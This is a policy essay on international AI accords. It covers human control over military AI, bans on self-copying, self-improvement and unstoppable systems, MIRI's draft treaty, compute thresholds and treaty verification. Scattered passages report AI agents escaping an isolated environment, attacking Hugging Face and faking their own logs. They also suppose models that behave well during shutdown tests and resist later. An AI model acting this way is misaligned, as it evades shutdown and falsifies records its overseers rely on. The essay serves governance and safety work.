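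A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 166 to 5, with five abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, saying it could lead to a global regime with centralised control over the technology. The nuclear resolution received 51 fewer votes in favour, which suggests that many governments willing to discuss military AI in general were reluctant to make commitments on nuclear command. The United States had accepted much the same principle as the nuclear resolution in a statement with China a year earlier, under a different president.

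When President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the two reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions beyond those about nuclear weapons. The evidence is a television interview that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several versions of the agreement from the interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, short for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI). In another, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. These versions would set very different limits, because an automated response to a single drone is a military decision but hardly a major operation.

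Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint written declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". This account describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement, and it does not mention military decisions.

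| Source | Form | What humans are to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Statements by both governments | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN First Committee, November 2025 | Non-binding resolution | Ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Bessent on Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Television interview | Involvement in any military decision, or only in major operations |
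| Xinhua on Trump and Xi, November 2026 | News agency report | Control of AI in general |

Being involved in a decision is much weaker than controlling it, since even an officer who receives a copy of an order is involved. Bessent's term for AI, "superintelligence", adds another difficulty. Read literally, a promise about superintelligence does not cover the ordinary software that armies already use. The Finnish-Norwegian call for human direction, oversight and control does not explain how the three differ. Someone can oversee a system by watching it without being able to stop it.

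Before Trump and Xi met in September, Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, urged the American and Chinese governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* traces the proposal to a long-running dialogue between experts from the two countries. Jiang also wants explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

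The phrase "meaningful human control" could mislead. Suppose three navies use AI to defend their computer networks, and all promise meaningful human control over counterattacks. In the first navy, an officer must approve each counterattack. The second navy's system strikes back unless an officer cancels within 30 seconds. In the third, an admiral approves a set of rules in January and the system applies them all year. Each government could say in good faith that it had kept its promise, but an enemy that knew only the promise could not tell whether a person had chosen to order a particular counterattack.

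Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who took part in the same dialogue, proposed a stricter test for the most dangerous targets, under which only humans would have authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This would rule out the second navy's design, because an officer who stays silent has not initiated an attack. It would probably also rule out the third, unless the admiral's approval in January counts as initiating every later attack.

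Even individual approval can become a formality. If a system proposed 600 counterattacks an hour to one officer, the officer would have six seconds for each. To prevent this, an accord would have to specify the decision, who makes it and the minimum that person must know. It could require an authorised officer to approve each attack after seeing evidence that did not come from the system proposing it. Governments might accept such a rule for cyberattacks. For nuclear weapons, they would have to describe how they assess a warning and issue a launch order, which nuclear-armed states keep secret. That may be one reason Biden and Xi agreed on a principle and left out the details.

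## How to ban something that cannot be undone

An accord that reserves the term "loss of control" for a runaway AI system still has to specify when a government has broken the ban. Governments enforce most bans after a violation. When inspectors find an illegal stock of chemical weapons, for example, other governments can demand its destruction and punish the state that built it. Proof that people have irreversibly lost control of an AI system would come too late for anyone to restore control, though other states could perhaps still punish the government responsible.

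There might never be conclusive proof that an outcome is irreversible, because that is a claim about the future and the evidence can only show that every attempt to reverse the outcome has failed so far. Engineers who have hunted for copies of a rogue model for three years might still find the last one in the fourth, so an accused government could always ask for more time.

An accord therefore has to ban precursors that somebody can detect in time. But every plausible precursor also occurs in harmless systems, because software routinely copies files, writes code and runs without interruption.

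### Irreversible, or only very expensive

Few outcomes are strictly irreversible. Deaths are, and human extinction is the extreme case. Publishing a file comes close, because nobody can prove that all the copies are gone. Most other outcomes that people call irreversible could be undone, but only with more effort or harm than anyone wants to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts both kinds of outcome as loss of control.

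Suppose an AI program starts spreading by itself between computers. After an hour it is on five machines, and a technician can wipe them all. After a week it is on 50,000 machines in 60 countries, and governments could remove it only by disconnecting whole networks. After a year it is on so many computers in banks and hospitals that no government will accept the disruption of removing it. Removal was always possible, but it became more disruptive and expensive, and a rich country could have managed it at a later stage than a poor one.

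An accord can deal with hard-to-reverse outcomes partly after they happen, by obliging parties to help with the clean-up and compensate those affected. It could also presume that control is lost if the operator has not regained it within, say, 30 days. That would let the parties reach a verdict while a remedy was still possible, although 30 days may be far too long if the system spreads quickly. For strictly irreversible outcomes, only rules that apply beforehand are useful.

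### Copying itself

The Beijing scientists and the organisers of the Global Call both suggest banning AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. Copying would make a runaway system much harder to stop, because somebody would have to find every copy on outside servers. Researchers have already built a working prototype of a virus that uses open-weight models to break into computers and then runs on their processors (Clark, *Import AI 467*).

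The people who built that virus wanted it to spread, and a criminal who released one would too, so a ban on copying "without human approval" would cover neither case. It would also miss a system that never copied itself but gained influence by deceiving the staff of the company running it.

A ban on copying a model without a person's approval would cover a lot of routine computing. Cloud services start extra copies of a model when traffic rises, and no person approves each one. The operator could approve all such copying in advance, but a blanket approval could cover almost anything. A better rule would ban copying to computers that the operator has no right to use. This would leave cloud services alone and would cover a criminal who copies a model onto other people's computers.

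The Beijing statement applies to systems that are able to copy themselves, whether or not they do. Copying a file is easy, so any competent AI agent that can read its own weights can copy them. In practice, banning this ability would require developers to store a model's weights where the model cannot access them. That is a reasonable requirement, but the accord should state it directly.

### AI that improves AI

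In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. This process could make a manageable model unmanageable before anyone had time to respond, so a ban on it would apply early. The ban would not cover dangerous models that people had designed without much help from AI.

But AI companies already use AI for a growing share of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026, though they could not yet design their own successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is doubtful, but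 such a large rise in six months is hard to dismiss.

A ban on all AI help with AI research would halt the industry, so most proposals require some human involvement but differ on how much. The Global Call's example requires "explicit human authorisation" for significant improvements. The California governor's office describes the danger as a model designing its successor "without human input", according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the world must avoid self-improvement without human "oversight". A manager who approves a month of automated experiments with one click has authorised them and given some input, but has overseen very little.

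A waiting period would be easier to define. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company can check the delay, that safety and security research is exempt, and that Anthropic decides which research qualifies. These criticisms are fair, but outside auditors could check the delay, and a legal definition of exempt research would limit Anthropic's discretion. A delay gives people a fixed period to examine each model before it helps build the next, although it does not stop the loop.

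### The off switch

The termination principle addresses the most intuitive precursor to loss of control, a system that people cannot shut down immediately. It would cover a model that resists being switched off, but not a gradual handover in which people are afraid to use a working off switch.

Immediate shutdown can itself be dangerous, for example when a system is landing an aircraft or balancing a power grid. The rule would therefore need to allow an orderly handover to people or to simpler software.

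Open-weight models make it hard to word a ban on systems that cannot be switched off, because each user can switch off their own copy but nobody can switch off all the copies. The ban would allow these models if "system" means a single running copy, but if it means the model, the ban would outlaw all of them, including small ones that could not hurt anyone. The Global Call leaves that choice to negotiators.

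Testing whether an off switch works also gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that recognised a shutdown test could comply during the test and resist later.

### Publishing the weights

A ban on publishing the weights of models above a capability threshold targets an irreversible act. The ban would not cover stolen weights, or models that developers publish just below the threshold and others then improve. It also would not affect models that a company keeps private, where self-improvement would probably happen first.

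A ban on open weights would hurt people who rely on them for good reasons. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside company, and safety researchers often need to look inside a model. Countries without a frontier developer would depend even more on those that have one.

Regulators may get some advance warning of dangerous open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities that closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. If that gap persists and also applies to other dangerous capabilities, regulators would see a new danger in closed models about half a year before anyone could release a comparable open-weight model. That is enough time to update an annex, but probably not to negotiate a treaty.

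### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the most complete attempt to prevent an irreversible outcome by banning its precursors. MIRI, an American research organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like current methods. The draft agreement is meant to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades.

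The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the parties presume that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits on AI training without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would then have to prove only how much computing power the developer used, not what it intended.

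The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and it also bans further training above 10^23 operations on existing models. Dozens of existing models exceed the 10^24 limit, and the weights of many are public. MIRI reasons that governments cannot stop people from using those models but can stop anyone from greatly improving them.

For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would have to hand over their code and give inspectors supervised access to their data. They could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. A run of 10^22 operations would take about a week on 16 H100 chips, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach that threshold by accident.

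MIRI would rather limit models' capabilities than the computing used to train them. It chose to limit computing because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training a model, but nobody can reliably predict the model's capabilities. Since MIRI does not know where the point of no return lies, it set the limit below the level at which it expected models to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin for improvements in training methods.

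MIRI cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone equaled about two years of progress. If this trend continued, dangerous models would eventually run on home computers, which governments could monitor only by very intrusive means, if at all.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

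This would prohibit a great deal of harmless activity. A mathematician who published a more efficient training method would probably be in breach, even if they had never trained a model. MIRI accepts that its plan would sacrifice useful technology and create some risk of government abuse, and that political support for it does not yet exist. It argues that the alternative is worse and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

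If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version for the general public, has the same numerical limits, but by default it treats a training run as approved if the inspecting agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time. This is a sensible way to stop officials from delaying harmless work, but it is the wrong default for a ban on something irreversible, because a dangerous run could go ahead only because the agency was too understaffed to respond in time.

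One of the draft's assumptions is also outdated. In August 2025 MIRI did not think existing models could clearly speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so it concentrated on the training of new ones. It wrote that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people use them. Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that models have reached this point or are close to it. An accord based on the draft would now need much more intrusive rules on what companies do with the models they already have.

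### An American bill and a Californian proposal

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States and direct the government to seek international agreements against it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition is close to MIRI's and covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The leading models of late 2026 arguably meet the second definition, so the bill could ban existing products as well as future ones.

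The bill's precursors are more precise. A new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. Inspectors could test for both, but removing them is harder. Subverting a shutdown command takes little more than skill with computers and access to the right files. A developer can train a model not to do it, but could hardly remove the ability without making the model worse at programming. Common Dreams describes the bill more strictly, as prohibiting any program with this capability, which, read literally, would outlaw most good coding models.

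California's proposal would restrict less of today's AI industry. A state report of November 2026 recommends letting officials order a model shut down if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, although developers could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed.

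Companies would be the first responsible for containing a problem, and California would step in if they could not or would not, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would need plans, drawn up with their cloud providers, for stopping training and disabling agents. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit that research, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

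| | MIRI draft | US bill | California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Model treaty text | Bill in Congress | Recommendations to the state legislature |
| Trigger | Training above a compute limit, or restricted research | Superintelligence, or a dangerous capability | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control |
| When it applies | Before training | At every stage | When the danger is serious or imminent |
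| Result | The run cannot start, or must stop | Removal of the capability or destruction of the system, with up to 20 years in prison for violators | A temporary shutdown |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to build in such a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The summer's security incidents made the idea more popular. But officials would need compelling evidence before using one, and evidence of an unprecedented event may not exist until very late. Models already running on independent outside servers would also be difficult to disable, according to the state's report. A kill switch would therefore be nearly useless against a model that had escaped or that its developer had published, though it would be useful against one on a company's own computers.

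### Does a compute threshold still work?

The people who drafted California's 2025 law on frontier models already called compute thresholds an imperfect starting point when the state adopted it, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, so the disclosure gave the law's drafters a reason to worry.

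Anthropic, one of the leading developers, says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, so an accord that applied only above that threshold would have missed them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company treated 10^26 as a starting point for regulation when it supported California's law, but has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. He added that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible.

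The disclosure led to a debate on the forum LessWrong. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, since the figure includes all stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could now produce a similar model with a third of that. If so, a limit of 10^26 would have covered the model when Anthropic first trained it but might not cover a similar model trained today.

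MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower and would probably have stopped most of these models. But at the rate of progress MIRI cites, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only 10^24 in a little over four years. This is the strongest argument for MIRI's research restrictions, because without them a compute limit would become less effective over time.

Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers usually track its logarithm, called loss, which is lower when predictions are better. Companies would agree on a loss limit and promise not to go below it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. An advantage over counting operations is that developers could not use better training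 methods to get around the limit, because those methods also lower the loss.

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but argued that loss is not enough by itself. Companies measure it after the first stage of training, and later training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) can greatly improve a model without changing the loss. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, illustrates this. The capability score in the table combines many tests.

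| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan would instead combine measures such as capability scores after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and on-site outside auditors. The combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, but also harder for governments to write into an accord.

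Compute still has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts. An accord could therefore use a low compute threshold to decide which projects inspectors must watch, and capability tests during training to decide which must stop.

### Illustration: a line at one eighth

Governments take time to act, so wherever the line is, they have to start before a model reaches it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous capability doubles every four months and that governments take a year to respond. The capability would double three times in that year, growing eightfold, so governments would have to start by the time it reached one eighth of the dangerous level.

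In general, the line has to be at the dangerous level divided by 2^(response time ÷ doubling time).

| Doubling time | Response time | Where the line must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 1/8 of the dangerous level |
| 3 months | 12 months | 1/16 |
| 4 months | 18 months | About 1/23 |
| 4 months | 1 month | About 5/6 |

The last row shows why California's power to halt a model matters. A government that can stop a model within a month can set its limit much closer to the real danger, and allow far more harmless work, than a slower government can. However, a quick halt doesn't help once the weights are public.

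A doubling time of four months is realistic for some measures. METR estimates the longest programming task a model can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this rose from 40 minutes for a model released in December 2024 to 12 hours for one released in February 2026, which works out to a doubling about every three and a half months. But METR's range for the later model ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, a government that needs a year to act would have to set the line at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If it was 66 hours, the line would have to be at about a fiftieth. Progress may also be speeding up, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

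*General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection. AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, so "one eighth of the dangerous level" may not correspond to anything a tester could find. The objection is sound, but it does not refute the argument about time. Governments still have to act at least one response time before the danger arrives, and if they cannot measure how far away it is, they have more reason to act early.

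### A draft clause, tested on three cases

A ban that followed from this might read:

> Each party shall prevent anyone under its jurisdiction, including its own agencies, from running or publishing an AI system above the capability level in the annex. A system is exempt if independent testers have shown that a named operator can stop every copy of it within one hour, even when the testers instruct the system to resist.

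The clause uses the off switch as its precursor and puts the burden of proof on the developer. The annex would set the capability level well below the point of danger, for the reason in the illustration, and would describe how to safely hand over any service that people depend on. A cloud service that started thousands of copies at busy times would comply if its operator could stop them all.

If testers had confirmed before July that OpenAI could stop all its agents within an hour, the company would have complied with the clause, but the attack on Hugging Face could still have happened because OpenAI did not realise it needed to stop them. The clause covers only the ability to stop a system, so a separate duty to monitor agents and report incidents would have to address this problem.

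The clause is also circular. Testers have to run a system to find out whether anyone can stop it, but the clause forbids running it until they know. The annex would need an exception for tests on isolated computers, but in the July incident OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Testing at several points during training would reduce the risk, because testers would test weaker versions of the system first.

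**An open-weight release.** The clause forbids a company from publishing the weights of a model above the level set in the annex, even if the model has never resisted human control, because nobody can stop every copy of a published model. The clause does not apply below that level, so governments that want open models would put most of their effort into raising it. They would have a good argument if the level were so low that it covered models already in free circulation.

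**A model that trains its successor.** A company leaves an AI system running over a weekend to design and train a better one. The clause allows this if the operator can stop the first system and all its copies. But the successor is a new system, so nobody may run it outside the testing exception until testers have checked it too. People can therefore decide whether to proceed from one generation to the next, which is roughly what a ban on self-improvement without human approval is meant to achieve, and nobody has to define "improvement". The clause would fail if the first system improved itself continuously without producing a separate successor. To cover that, the annex would have to specify how much a system can change before it counts as new.

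## Checking compliance and keeping the definitions current

An accord could let companies run a powerful AI system once independent testers have approved it, but this will work only if other governments believe the testers. Drafters therefore have to decide what would prove a breach while they are still wording the ban, or they may forbid something nobody can check.

The wording of the voluntary accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in autumn 2026 makes compliance impossible to check. In it, the signatories "believe each company should implement" several layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States objects that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because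 no evidence could show that a company had broken such a promise.

The evidence needed to verify even a firm promise depends on what it forbids. If an accord bans unregistered clusters of AI chips, inspectors at a data centre can count the chips. If it bans large training runs, they also need to know what the chips have been doing. If it bans training a model to help a weapons programme, inspectors might not learn the model's purpose from the chips and logs, so they would need messages between managers, purchase orders or an employee willing to talk.

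A purpose-based ban on AI would therefore need something countable beside it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test has its limit on quantities.

### What inspectors may see under three weapons treaties

Chemical weapons inspections start from declarations in which each party tells the OPCW which of its plants make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors then visit to compare the declaration with the equipment and records, sometimes taking samples. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the inspectorate at about 100 people.

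A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection there. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). It can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. The host government cannot refuse the inspection, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's verification annex lets it remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to analyse samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals.

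The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state log off its computers during a challenge inspection. This does little to hide a nerve agent plant, but it would hide an AI model completely, so an AI accord could not copy that rule. The state may also limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. This is a better precedent for AI testers, who could likewise report only whether a model had passed.

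The IAEA tracks nuclear material. States declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the accounts, seal containers and install cameras. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. For decades, inspectors looked mainly at what states had declared, and Iraq took advantage of this. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere in the same complex.

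In 1997 the IAEA responded with an additional protocol, which states can choose to accept. It gives inspectors more information, short-notice access to more places and the right to take swabs for traces of nuclear material. Iran had not accepted it when an exiled opposition group revealed the country's secret enrichment programme in 2002.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its parties have agreed to exchange information on laboratories and disease outbreaks every year, but many don't, and nobody checks what the others send. A party with a complaint can take it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

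Negotiators tried to fix this between 1995 and 2001, with a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and an organisation to oversee them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a government that hid its weapons work well and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The talks collapsed that year.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are discussing verification again, in a working group they set up in December 2022. The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. It decides by consensus, so one government can block a result. The convention still has no inspectorate. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to verify compliance with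 the convention, but he did not explain how it would work.

The lack of inspectors also hurts governments that have done nothing wrong. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with it. Most governments did not believe the claim, but no standing body could visit the laboratories and refute it.

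The American objections from 2001 are likely to come up again in any talks on AI. Inspectors would need to see files that contain an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a government could keep a forbidden model where nobody thought to look. Whether these objections are decisive depends on what the inspectors are looking for, because some parts of AI development are much harder to hide than a small biology laboratory.

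The choice of inspectors depends mostly on how many states take part. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and found that two-party treaties used this kind of mutual inspection 95% of the time, while treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time. The United States and China could therefore probably exchange inspectors under an agreement between only the two of them, but an accord among 100 states would need an organisation to carry out inspections.

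### Four kinds of evidence about AI

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. That is plausible for how models are built, but the two bans are about results, and no single kind of evidence covers both bans well.

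| Evidence | Help with WMD | Loss of control | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Who could train a model capable enough to help | Who could train or run very capable systems | What an already trained model can do, and small-scale retraining |
| Training records | Whether the developer used dangerous biology or chemistry data | How large the run was and how much of the work AI did | Runs left out of the records, and changes that others make later |
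| Capability evaluations | What help the model can give without its safeguards | Whether it can evade monitoring or resist shutdown in a test | Abilities the testers failed to bring out, and behaviour outside the test |
| Incident reports | Misuse that a company noticed | Escapes and break-ins that a company noticed | Everything nobody noticed, and most uses of open-weight copies |

Hardware is the easiest of these to inspect. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can measure computing power using measures such as operations per second and memory, and only a small number of companies have enough for frontier work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. States could verify some of these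 agreements with existing hardware, but others would require major investment in new equipment.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to determine how the chips are being used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from MIRI, starts by having them check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The draft envisages eventually using tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips for this check, but gives inspectors continuous physical access in the meantime.

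The limit on training compute affects how often inspectors have to be on site. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 58 days, so an inspector who came once a month would find it in progress. A run of 10^24 operations would take about 14 hours, so a developer could start it after the inspectors left on Friday and delete the evidence before they returned. The lower limit is safer in principle, but enforcing it requires cameras, monitored chips or permanent on-site inspectors.

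Training records help to close that gap, much as the IAEA's accounts do for plutonium. In a 30-day month, the same data centre has 14.4 million chip-hours available. If its records account for only 9 million, the missing 5.4 million are enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations, or almost 20 runs of 10^24. The operator might have an innocent explanation, such as idle or broken chips, but inspectors would know to ask. They could also repeat a randomly chosen stretch of a declared run to see whether it produced the recorded result, which makes the records harder to falsify.

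Chip counts and training records would not have exposed the stranger who retrained the open-weight biology model, because a few rented chips could have been enough. Records might show that a developer excluded the most dangerous virus data from training, but the model may still have learned the same information from other sources.

Incident reports are the cheapest evidence to collect, and the only kind that comes from real use. But somebody has to notice the incident first, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that attack also faked some of their own logs, so an accord should require companies to keep logs that the monitored system cannot alter. Incident reports are also of limited use for checking compliance with the weapons ban, because an attacker who gets useful help has a strong incentive not to report it.

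Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose combining such evidence in layers. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and other sites when the network detected an anomaly or a party requested an inspection. Some anomalies, such as a sudden jump in a building's electricity use, would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is meant to address the problem with the OPCW's challenge inspections, which have gone unused because governments are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally.

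A trigger sensitive enough to catch small clusters would raise many false alarms, and inspectors would spend much of their time visiting cryptocurrency miners and film studios. A trigger set high enough to avoid this would catch only the largest projects, which governments probably already know about through satellite images and intelligence. Arms control treaties have sometimes protected such methods by forbidding the parties to interfere with them or hide from them. All 17 such clauses in the database come from two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should at least not obstruct national monitoring.

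### What a passed test proves

A capability evaluation can provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous. If testers get the model to guide a novice through a difficult step in making a weapon, the model has that ability. If they don't succeed, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, stopped too early or given it poor supporting software. A failed attempt is also weak evidence of what the model could do after more training.

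Testing can miss rare failures. If a model gives forbidden help once in every 1,000 varied attempts, a test of 3,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the public then made a million similar attempts, the model would give that help about 1,000 times.

Finke describes a case in which testers with good incentives together spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

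Tests for loss of control are also meant to predict how a model will behave outside the test, whereas a test of chemistry knowledge only measures what it can do. The prediction fails if the model recognises the test and behaves differently afterwards. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, but they cannot test a model in a situation where it could actually escape human control.

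If an accord forbids any model that "has been shown" to help with weapons, a developer can comply by testing badly. If it allows only models that certainly cannot help, no capable model will qualify. A workable clause would specify how thorough the testing must be, such as how many hours the testers get, what expertise they have, and whether they can retrain the model and see its internal workings. A developer would comply by passing those tests, with the shared understanding that a pass does not prove the model is safe. The draft clause on shutdown in the previous section has the same limitation, because an operator who stops every copy today has not proved that they could do so later.

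### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, according to its announcement *An update on independent evaluators*. This access let them see much more than a test normally shows. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

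OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

People inside a company can learn things that tests of a finished model would not reveal. They may be able to find out whether staff took an alarming result seriously, whether a safeguard was on during internal use, and whether the model in the published tests is the one customers get. MIRI's draft similarly relies on interviews and whistleblowers, because counting chips would not show that a researcher was working on a forbidden method.

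The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank, and the bank cannot refuse the examiner. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. The arrangements are a real improvement on a company assessing itself, but a company under financial pressure could end them or narrow their scope.

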